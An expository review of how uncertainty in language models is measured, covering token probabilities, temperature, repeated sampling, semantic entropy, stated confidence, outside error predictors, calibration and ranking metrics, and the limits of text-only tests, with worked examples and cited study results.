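# Logits, activation probes and semantic entropy: the tools for testing claims about language model uncertainty

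## What a language model exposes and what "uncertain" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT build their answers by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. The answers are fluent whether or not they are right, and the field of uncertainty quantification studies how to tell which ones to trust. Some researchers compare repeated answers to the same question, some read the probabilities behind a single answer, and others record the numbers inside the network while it runs. Claims about models range from the modest (this answer may be wrong) to the psychological (the model knows it is unsure, or hides it). Whether a measurement can test a claim depends on which part of the process each concerns.

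### From a question to an answer

When a language model is given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. A series of layers then updates these vectors, with each layer mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, or hidden state.

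At the last position of the prompt, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of logits, one raw score per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks one token. The model appends that token to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end marker.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as two steps. The input and the model's parameters determine a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position, and a decoding procedure then maps those distributions to text. Randomness enters at the second step. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, even a model with nearly flat probabilities will give the same answer every time.

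Suppose that only three tokens compete for the answer, with logits of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. Temperature, a setting that the user of the model may control, divides the logits before this step:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The same three logits then yield these probabilities, with rounding:

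| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens without changing their ranking. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is the usual measure of this spread. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and here it rises from 0.44 to 0.83 to 1.02 as the temperature increases. Variation in sampled answers therefore depends on both the model and the temperature.

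Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which cannot be recovered at any later stage. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because only the differences between logits matter. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 1 makes one token e (about 2.7) times as probable as the other.

Most answers are several tokens long. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*). Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

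### The ladder of access

An experimenter can step in at several points along this path, if the owner of the model allows it.

| Access | What the experimenter can do | What the example yields |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send a prompt and read the answer | "Canberra" |
| Text with control of sampling | Set the temperature and repeat the prompt | About 13 Canberra, 5 Sydney and 2 Melbourne in 20 runs |
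| Top log-probabilities | Read the log-probabilities of a few leading tokens | −0.41 for Canberra and −1.41 for Sydney; a top-two list omits Melbourne |
| Full logits | Read the score of every token at every step | 2, 1, 0 and the scores of the rest of the vocabulary |
| Reading activations | Record the vectors at chosen layers and positions | The model's state before the answer begins |
| Changing activations | Add to or overwrite a vector while the model runs | Whether the change moves the answer from Canberra to Sydney |

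Each level of access includes the ones below it. Anyone who has the final activation and the output matrix can compute the logits, and from the logits can compute probabilities and draw samples at any temperature. Recovering a higher level from a lower one is harder, but it can sometimes be approximated. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates next-token probabilities from text alone by repeatedly sampling the next token after the same prefix and counting how often a given token appears. Up to 16 samples per prefix were enough for that paper's purpose, which required only a roughly correct ranking, but they are too few to estimate the probabilities of rare tokens reliably. In the example, 16 draws at a temperature of 1 would miss Melbourne about 22 per cent of the time.

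Researchers usually group these levels of access into "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box", but they draw the lines in different places. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes log-probabilities, logits and a view of inner activations as grey-box, and reserves white-box for full access, including the ability to change internal states. Kang and colleagues class logits as grey-box but hidden states as white-box. Ou and colleagues have no grey category, so they class even token probabilities as white-box. Semantic entropy, which measures spread over the meanings of answers, is grey-box in Kang and colleagues' survey and white-box in Ou and colleagues'. Naming the exact level of access avoids this confusion. It also matters in practice, because some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for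 a few top tokens and others return none, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes.

### Five kinds of claim

"The model is uncertain" can mean at least five things:

- Error: "The model's answer about Australia's capital is probably wrong."
- Distribution: "Over twenty runs, the model names three different capitals."
- Encoding: "Some internal state differs between questions the model answers steadily and questions on which it wavers."
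- Use: "That internal state makes the model decline to answer."
- Report: "When the model states 60 per cent confidence, the number reflects that internal state."

Ordinary phrases tend to combine these claims. Saying that a model hides its uncertainty means that it encodes the uncertainty but does not report it. Saying that a model "knows" it is uncertain usually means that it both encodes the uncertainty and uses it. The claims need to be separated because one can be true of a model while another is false.

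A model that absorbed a common misconception might name Sydney as Australia's capital in all twenty runs, making its answers consistent but wrong. The conference paper *Position* (2026) bases its case on such stable errors. It argues that most current methods measure how well a model's answers agree with one another, which differs from how well they agree with the facts. That distinction is logically sound, but agreement can still be useful because, on many sets of questions, the answers a model repeats also tend to be correct.

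A model's sampled answers can also vary, and its activations can predict that spread, without much of an internal state behind it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes mostly succeeded within the first layer or two. But in nine of eleven combinations of model and question set, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well, so the probes may have detected little more than the wording.

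Even if the state exists in the activations, it might not affect what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence computed from log-probabilities and confidence stated in words each help predict when a model will abstain, even after controlling for the other. This is consistent with the model using the state, but it is only a correlation. Testing whether the state drives abstention requires intervening on the state itself.

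A model's stated confidence can also conflict with its behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. In a separate prompt the same models could answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under those rules, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model with 90 per cent confidence should never pass. On the questions with stated confidence of 90 or more, the models passed 26.8 per cent of the time. Either the number or the choice failed to reflect whatever state lay behind the answer, and we can't tell which from the text alone. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers another interpretation, that stated confidence signals readiness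 to stand by an answer. If so, a report could accurately reflect an internal state and still be a weak guide to error.

### Missing knowledge and questions with several answers

The standard terms for the gap between spread and error are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in what is being predicted. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra training data would let a model improve on a prediction of 50 per cent heads. High certainty about either outcome would be a mistake. Toney and Wails's *Certain but not Probable?* studies cases like this, in which a model's token probabilities should match known odds.

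Factual questions can resemble coins. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, contrast the hormone that a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, which can only be insulin, with the medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and other drugs are all plausible. They write p* for the true distribution over answers and p for the model's, and split total uncertainty into two parts:

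CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over answers drawn from the true distribution. H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the two become more different.

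Tomov and colleagues include a question about the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, and their estimate of p* gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model with exactly those probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 and an epistemic uncertainty of zero. If Anna were the only correct answer to a different question, and a model again put 0.67 on Elsa and 0.33 on Anna, the output distribution would be identical, but the epistemic uncertainty would be −log 0.33, or about 1.1. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that no function of the output distribution alone can distinguish such situations.

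In their experiments, they scored each method by how often it ranked a question with higher epistemic uncertainty above one with lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on trivia questions with one right answer. On two sets of questions with several right answers, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.67, and activation probes did little better. The exact size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because they estimated the true distributions from how often facts occur together in Wikipedia, a stand-in for training data that nobody outside the companies can see. The proof does not depend on those counts, but it covers only outputs, so the evidence about activations is experimental.

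Uncertainty can also come from an underspecified question, which the person who asked can clarify. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 matched triplets of questions to separate the cases. In each triplet, one version has a single answer, one has several valid answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. A model that lacks knowledge should abstain or look the answer up, a model with several valid answers can give any of them, and a model given an unclear question should ask what the user meant. The three models they tested hardly ever asked. They picked one interpretation and answered it, so their outputs could look certain even though the question was ambiguous. Having several valid answers can instead make a model look unsure when it knows them all. If it divides its probability equally among eight valid desert animals, each gets one eighth,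 and a method that treats low probability as doubt will penalise all eight.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that information about a question's ambiguity generally helped to predict a model's errors. One test question asked how many levels Pac-Man has. The answer is 256 in total, or 21 if one counts only those before the difficulty levels off. An error predictor that used semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 73.8 per cent chance of being wrong, and adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity cut this to almost zero. The ambiguity estimate was unreliable, though, at 0.53 for the Pac-Man question and 0.44 for a plainly unambiguous one about the number of lines in a sonnet.

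### Scoring a measure of uncertainty

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that the score matches the actual success rate, so answers scored 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination means that the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the scores' values.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

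Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and let every right answer score 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. The calibration is dreadful: if each score has its own bin, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.95, and the ECE is 0.48. A cut-off at 0.97 would catch every mistake, but a user who took 0.95 at face value would be wrong every time.

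The choice of bins alone can make ECE misleading. If the scores had been 0.52 and 0.48, separate bins would again give an ECE of 0.48, but one wide bin would give zero because its average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.5.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, describes the reverse failure, in which a model is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 30 per cent confidence on every question. Its ECE is near zero and its AUROC is 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on ECE alone for the same reason. This happens with real models. Ghosh and colleagues had all their signals for 842 questions. On those questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 after they recalibrated it, which was better than the 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers. But the stated values clustered near the average success rate, and sampling agreement separated right answers from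 wrong ones about twice as well by the measure they used.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. An experimenter can use labelled examples to adjust a badly calibrated score, but any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it cannot fix a bad ranking. In Grimbly's tests of seven models on a multiple-choice exam, the AUROC of token-probability confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in 16 African languages. To keep to its English error rate, a model could answer only 7.6 per cent of the African-language questions, and recalibration did not raise that share. AUROC also depends on the set of questions as well as the model. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched the African figure, the AUROC gap nearly vanished because confidence ranked those questions poorly in English as well.

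### Four positions on what to measure

Researchers disagree about whether to measure uncertainty from a model's text, its token probabilities or its activations. Some hold that text is enough, because repeated sampling and direct questions work on any model, even one whose owner exposes nothing else, and because users act on text. Defenders of token probabilities prefer to use them directly, since the model has already computed them and sampling gives only a noisy estimate that takes more computation. Proponents of semantic entropy object that these probabilities apply to strings of tokens, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as different answers, when only differences in meaning should matter. Those who work with probes and interventions study activations because a network may compute something about its own reliability that never reaches its outputs.

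## The case for testing with text alone

Anyone who can send a prompt can run a black-box test, and for many widely used models it is the only kind of test outsiders can run. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) note in *Pinocchio* that recent commercial models increasingly hide even token log-probabilities. The same text test works on those models and on freely downloadable ones, so its results can be compared across companies. Users also act on the text. If a chatbot gives three different doses for the same drug on three occasions, those answers are dangerous regardless of what the network computed to produce them. On ordinary factual questions, text-based tests also predict errors well.

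### Asking a model how sure it is

The most direct method is verbal confidence, in which an experimenter asks the model how confident it is in its answer. A single prompt can request both the answer and the confidence, or the experimenter can record the answer first, then show it to the model and ask how likely it is to be right. Hayes and colleagues ask for a number between 0 and 100, where 0 means certainly wrong. Over many questions, the experimenter checks whether higher numbers go with correct answers. None of these steps requires knowing how the network arrives at the number.

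The wording of the request matters a good deal. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared four versions. The first asks the model to reason, answer and state its confidence. The second asks for its two best candidates, with a confidence for each. The third is stricter and asks for a full distribution over several candidates and "none of the above", with confidences that add up to 1. For the capital of Australia, a reply might give Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.20, Melbourne 0.05 and none of the above 0.05. The fourth asks for a phrase such as "I am not very sure", which is converted to a score using a fixed table.

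On open-ended questions, a single reply in the distribution format had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the phrases. Wang and Zhang suggest that listing alternatives leads the model to compare them instead of rating one answer in isolation. They also warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication.

### Comparing repeated answers

Sample agreement doesn't require the model to assess its own uncertainty. The experimenter asks it the same question several times at a temperature above zero and scores how much the answers agree. For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can simply compare the answer letters. For free text, most methods use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a separate network that estimates whether one passage implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The NLI model takes only the text of the answers as input, so the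 method remains black-box.

One simple score averages the agreement over all pairs of answers:

U = 1 − (1 / M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here M is the number of samples, and sᵢⱼ measures how strongly answers i and j imply each other, from 0 to 1. Suppose five runs give Canberra three times and Sydney twice, and s is 1 for the same city and 0 for different ones. There are 25 ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself, and 9 + 4 = 13 of them agree, so U is 1 − 13/25 = 0.48. If all five answers were identical, U would be 0.

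Other methods differ in what they compare. SelfCheckGPT compares the answer a user received with extra samples and averages the probability that each sample contradicts it. It checks long answers sentence by sentence, which can show which sentences are doubtful. Discrete semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures the spread across groups. Perturbation methods rephrase the question before each run to test whether the answer stays the same.

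### How well the methods predict errors

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They drew 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three were open-ended: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). The fourth, TruthfulQA, targets common misconceptions and was multiple-choice. Methods that needed repeated answers generally used five samples at a temperature of 1. The table gives average AUROC for some of the leading methods, with semantic entropy for comparison.

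| Method | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution, one reply | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Stated distribution, averaged over samples | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.78 | not tested |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| T3 | not tested | 0.86 |

On open-ended questions, the best methods combined stated confidence with repeated questioning. SteerConf asks each question under prompts that range from very cautious to very confident, then multiplies the average stated confidence by measures of how consistent the confidence and the answers are. Methods in which several agents deliberate did little or no better on open-ended questions than the best plain sampling methods. Wang and Zhang suspect that the majority sometimes persuaded a correct minority to change its answer. On multiple-choice questions, the best methods used the known list of options.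 T3 has the model write a case for every option before rating them together.

No method performed best in every test, and good ranking did not guarantee good calibration. Under SteerConf, GPT-5-mini answered 96 per cent of the CoQA questions correctly but had an expected calibration error of 0.44, probably because the most cautious prompt lowered its confidence too much. None of the 24 methods used the tested model's logits or activations, so the evaluation doesn't show how much access to them would help.

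Semantic entropy can fail on harder questions. Hayes and colleagues drew ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 700 difficult questions, of which it got 21 per cent right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and 40 samples did no better than ten. The same code reached 0.74 on TriviaQA. Hayes and colleagues give two causes. The model often followed the same wrong line of reasoning in every sample, which is the stable error that agreement cannot detect. The NLI model, trained on short sentence pairs, also could not compare answers several paragraphs long. The average log-probability of Llama's tokens did even worse, at 0.41, so lack of access does not explain the failure.

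Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, also found that performance depends on the task. They ran 46 estimators, black-box and white-box, on three older open models. Text-only methods that look for contradictions among samples helped find wrong short answers and poorly supported long ones. They were less useful for checking whether a response stuck to a supplied document, or whether a model refused a question about something that does not exist. White-box methods were not reliably good either. For a given model, how the estimators ranked on one task had almost no relation to how they ranked on another.

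In one of the document tests, with Llama-2-13B, response length predicted unsupported statements better than any of the 46 estimators. Its AUROC was 0.75, against 0.69 for the best estimator, which used the model's attention weights. Anyone with the text can measure length. But among similarly long responses, length did barely better than chance, so it mainly separated long responses, which have more room for a mistake, from short ones.

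### Predicting errors from outside

An outside predictor estimates the probability that an answer is correct from the question and the text of a single answer, without questioning or resampling the model that wrote it. To build one such predictor, Pinocchio, Hayes and colleagues collected 32,419 answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on 20 question sets covering text and images, and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a separate network of 8 billion parameters to take a question and an answer, with optional tags naming the question set and the model, and output a token for "correct" or "incorrect". The probability comes from Pinocchio's own logits for those two tokens.

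Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from the same seven models. The verbal confidence of three of those models had an AUROC of 0.610 on a matched set of answers. Pinocchio averaged 0.814 on thirteen models absent from its training, including 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the training was finished.

Some of that success comes from differences in question difficulty. The name of the question set alone helps predict whether an answer is right, since the models got 88 per cent of one set right and 17 per cent of another. Without either tag, the AUROC fell to 0.813. To control for difficulty, Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions on which the seven models disagreed, and compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Pinocchio scored 0.726 on this test, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that ignored the answers. Adding or removing hedges such as "maybe" hardly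 changed its performance, so it was not relying only on cautious phrasing.

Unlike asking and resampling, the method needs thousands of graded answers, and the mix of models they come from matters. A version trained on only the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen ones. Performance ranged from 0.958 on one question set to 0.557 on another. The probabilities also transferred to new models less well than the rankings did. On four unseen open models, the calibration error was 0.259, although 100 graded answers from each model reduced it to 0.058.

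Pinocchio sees only the text of the question and answer, not GPT-6 Astra's activations, yet it can rank that model's right answers above its wrong ones about 80 per cent of the time. Predicting a model's errors therefore doesn't require access to any internal sense of uncertainty. The same must hold when the prediction comes from the model itself or from a probe on its activations. A high AUROC supports the claim that an answer is probably wrong, but it isn't evidence that the model has a sense of its own uncertainty, because a predictor can achieve the same score from the text alone.

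Better evidence that a model has private knowledge of itself would be that it predicts its own success more accurately than other models can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, looked for this advantage by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, presumably because Qwen knew more of the material. They then hid the answers so that knowing the material would help less. Private knowledge should then have given each model an advantage in predicting its own success, but neither had one. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.2 for Qwen.

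This test could have missed a small private advantage, because Llama answered about 78 per cent of the questions correctly and a rule that always predicted success would have been about as accurate as either model. Another result in the same paper is stronger evidence. With equal data and training time, a small predictor trained on the records of eight models judged Llama-3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for one trained on that model's record alone. Most of what the predictor learned about errors evidently applied to many models.

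Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reached a similar conclusion by asking 20 models whether they could answer particular questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs. If the models could judge their own abilities, one that answered yes for a problem should have done better on it than one that answered no. That advantage disappeared once they accounted for one model being stronger overall.

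However, a model's final yes or no can omit information that is present in its written reasoning. On three of the six sets of questions, a simple classifier using surface features of the models' reasoning predicted success better than their final yes or no. A negative result about the stated judgement therefore cannot be generalised to everything inside the network.

### What enough samples can settle

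Claims about distribution concern the outputs themselves, so text can settle them. If an experimenter knows the temperature and can draw as many independent samples as necessary, the share of samples with a given answer approaches its true probability. The only obstacle is cost. For an answer with probability p, the share observed in n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error r, and rearranging gives the number of samples:

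n = (1 − p) / (p r²)

For p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900. The typical error would then be a tenth of the probability, so estimates would mostly fall between 0.009 and 0.011.

| Probability of the answer | Samples for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 |

To estimate the probability of a rare answer, the experimenter needs to keep sampling until the answer has appeared about 100 times. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Finding out that a rare answer exists takes far fewer, since 300 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including an answer whose probability is 0.01 at least once. The five samples common in practice are far too few for either purpose. They miss an answer whose probability is 0.1 about 59 per cent of the time. Five samples may be enough to rank questions, but not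 to describe a distribution.

Someone with full logits can read the probability of a one-token answer from a single run. Repeated samples can reveal the same thing, so for this kind of claim logits only save effort. They save less when the model reasons before it answers. Moran and Whiting note that the reasoning largely fixes the probabilities of the final answer, so recovering the overall distribution takes repeated samples even with logits. Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning lead to Canberra and half to Sydney, and after each chain the chosen city has a probability of 0.99. Any single run would look nearly certain, even though the model gives each answer about half the time.

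Experimenters need to know the temperature because they cannot separate its effect from the model's own probabilities using samples alone. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 at a temperature of 1. An experimenter who knows the temperature T can undo its effect on a single token by raising each probability to the power T and dividing by the sum of the results. At a temperature of 2, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne had probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Squaring and rescaling these gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the values at a temperature of 1. This fails when a service discards unlikely tokens before sampling, as some do, because those tokens never appear in the samples.

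### Two networks with identical outputs

Suppose network A declines a question whenever an internal estimate of its own uncertainty passes a threshold. Network B has no such estimate, only a gigantic table, copied from A, that lists the probabilities of the next token after every possible text. The table is finite because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Any given reply is then equally likely from either network, and so is any result of an experiment that consists of sending prompts and collecting text.

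Bayes' rule gives the consequence:

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(text | A) / P(text | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The ratio in the first brackets is always 1, so the experiment does not change the odds. No amount of text can be used to settle a claim that is true of A and false of B. Token probabilities would not help either, because if two networks match on the probability of every text, they also match on the probability of every next token.

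This argument undermines claims about encoding, use and report, but not claims about error and distribution, since A and B make the same mistakes and vary in the same way. A declines because of its estimate, while B declines because the table contains a refusal. Both might reply "60 per cent" when asked for a confidence, but only in A could that number reflect an internal state of uncertainty.

Nobody could build B, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Real networks have to compress, and similar behaviour across a huge range of prompts might suggest similar computation. But a much smaller change can also create an internal difference that text can't reveal. We could add a component to an ordinary network that estimates how much its answers will vary and stores the estimate in a few extra activations. If no later layer uses those activations,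 the outputs stay exactly the same, even though only the new network has a dedicated internal estimate of its uncertainty. Whether training ever produces such unused estimates is an empirical question, but their size and computing requirements don't rule them out.

The more persuasive reply is that behaviour can support an inference without proving it. Realistic rival explanations seldom predict the same text for every prompt. Suppose a model's refusals could come from an internal estimate of uncertainty or from a habit of refusing questions that mention obscure names. An experimenter can write easy questions with obscure names and hard questions with famous ones. If the observed pattern of refusals has a probability of 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.3 under the second, it triples the odds in favour of the first. Moran and Whiting cite a 2025 experiment by Binder and colleagues in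 which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could. Such a result is evidence that the models have some private information, because it is harder to explain if they have none.

How far such an inference can be trusted depends on which rival explanations the experimenter has considered. The test can't rule out a rival that predicts the same answers on the prompts used, even if it predicts different answers on others. Moran and Whiting found that some models' confidence in mathematics seemed to track their own ability. But when asked whether they could solve a problem, the models trained to reason had tried to solve it, so their replies drew on the attempt rather than on any prior sense of their limits. The written reasoning showed this. Had the attempt taken place entirely within the activations, the yes and no answers would have been the same, and the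 experimenters could not have used the text to distinguish the two explanations.

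## The case for token probabilities and full logits

Those who favour token probabilities argue that a language model's uncertainty is the distribution it computes before each token, just as a 50 per cent chance of heads fully describes the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. When a model states its confidence, it is generating more text, drawn from a different distribution. On this view, anyone who can read the probabilities has little reason to rely on samples or stated confidence instead.

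Reading the probabilities directly avoids drawing the thousands of samples needed to estimate how likely a rare answer is. It also usually avoids the problem of an unknown temperature, because OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a common program for running open models, typically return log-probabilities computed at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature is used to pick the tokens (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025, *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*).

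An experimenter with the model's weights can also score existing text. Agnimo and colleagues needed token probabilities for answers that people had already marked for errors, and those marks would not have applied to newly sampled answers. So they fed each stored answer back through the model that generated it and recorded the probability of every token given the ones before it, a technique called teacher forcing.

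Probabilities built from tokens can also be more accurate than the numbers a model states, as Dixon (2026) found in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, using market reports compiled from Federal Reserve data. However, Dixon had to calibrate the token-based probabilities against known cases, and the order of the evidence in the prompt still affected them.

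### Turning token scores into one number

A distribution over 100,000 tokens at every step is too much to compare across questions, so researchers reduce it to a single score. The simplest is the sequence log-probability of an answer s to a question x:

log p(s | x) = Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

For the earlier three-token answer with a probability of 0.36, this is −1.02. The length-normalised form divides by the number of tokens N:

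(1/N) log p(s | x)

The mean log probability of the three tokens here is −0.34. Raising e to that power gives 0.71, the geometric mean of their probabilities. Perplexity, another common score, is the reciprocal of the geometric mean.

Token entropy uses the whole distribution at one step instead of the probability of the chosen token:

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) log p(v | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

where v runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the entropy at a temperature of 1 is 0.83 nats whichever city the model names, whereas the log-probability is −0.41 for Canberra and −2.41 for Melbourne. Researchers usually average token entropy over the answer.

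Predictive entropy applies the same formula to whole answers:

H(S | x) = −Σₛ p(s | x) log p(s | x) ≈ −(1/K) Σₖ log p(sₖ | x)

Nobody can add up every possible string, so the expression on the right averages over K sampled answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, warn that this average is difficult to estimate because improbable answers have large negative logarithms that dominate it. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) instead draws ten answers and computes entropy from how often each one appears. This estimate needs only text, but it cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, however varied the model's answers are.

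For a yes-or-no question, the logit margin is enough:

m = z_YES − z_NO = log(p_YES / p_NO)

If the margin m is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, the probability of YES, ignoring all other tokens, is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Since the margin depends only on the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, it can be calculated exactly from a short list of token probabilities that includes both. Researchers also use the margin as the baseline that a probe on activations has to beat.

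*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), which turns any question into a true-or-false one. The experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of "True" instead of the reply. In the original version, as Kuhn and colleagues describe it, the experimenter also samples several answers before asking about one. Many later versions divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so the score depends only on the logit margin between those two tokens. According to the documentation of *UQLM*, a software toolkit by Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), P(True) requires one extra generation per answer, while scores taken from the original answer's token probabilities require none.

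### How well the scores predict errors

Moslonka and colleagues tested average token entropy on four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, using only the top 15 log-probabilities at each step. They also trained a weighted version on graded answers. It learned a weight for each rank in the list and used the most uncertain step in each answer. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA. Its text-only baseline is SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten sampled answers.

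| Model | Average token entropy | Trained version | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Each entropy score took about 80 microseconds to compute, while SelfCheckGPT took at least ten seconds. But the trained version had been fitted on TriviaQA itself. On WebQuestions, a different set of factual questions, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.73, and plain entropy did slightly worse. Both methods did better at detecting missing information. When the models answered questions about a company report with or without the relevant pages, average entropy distinguished the two cases with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.91.

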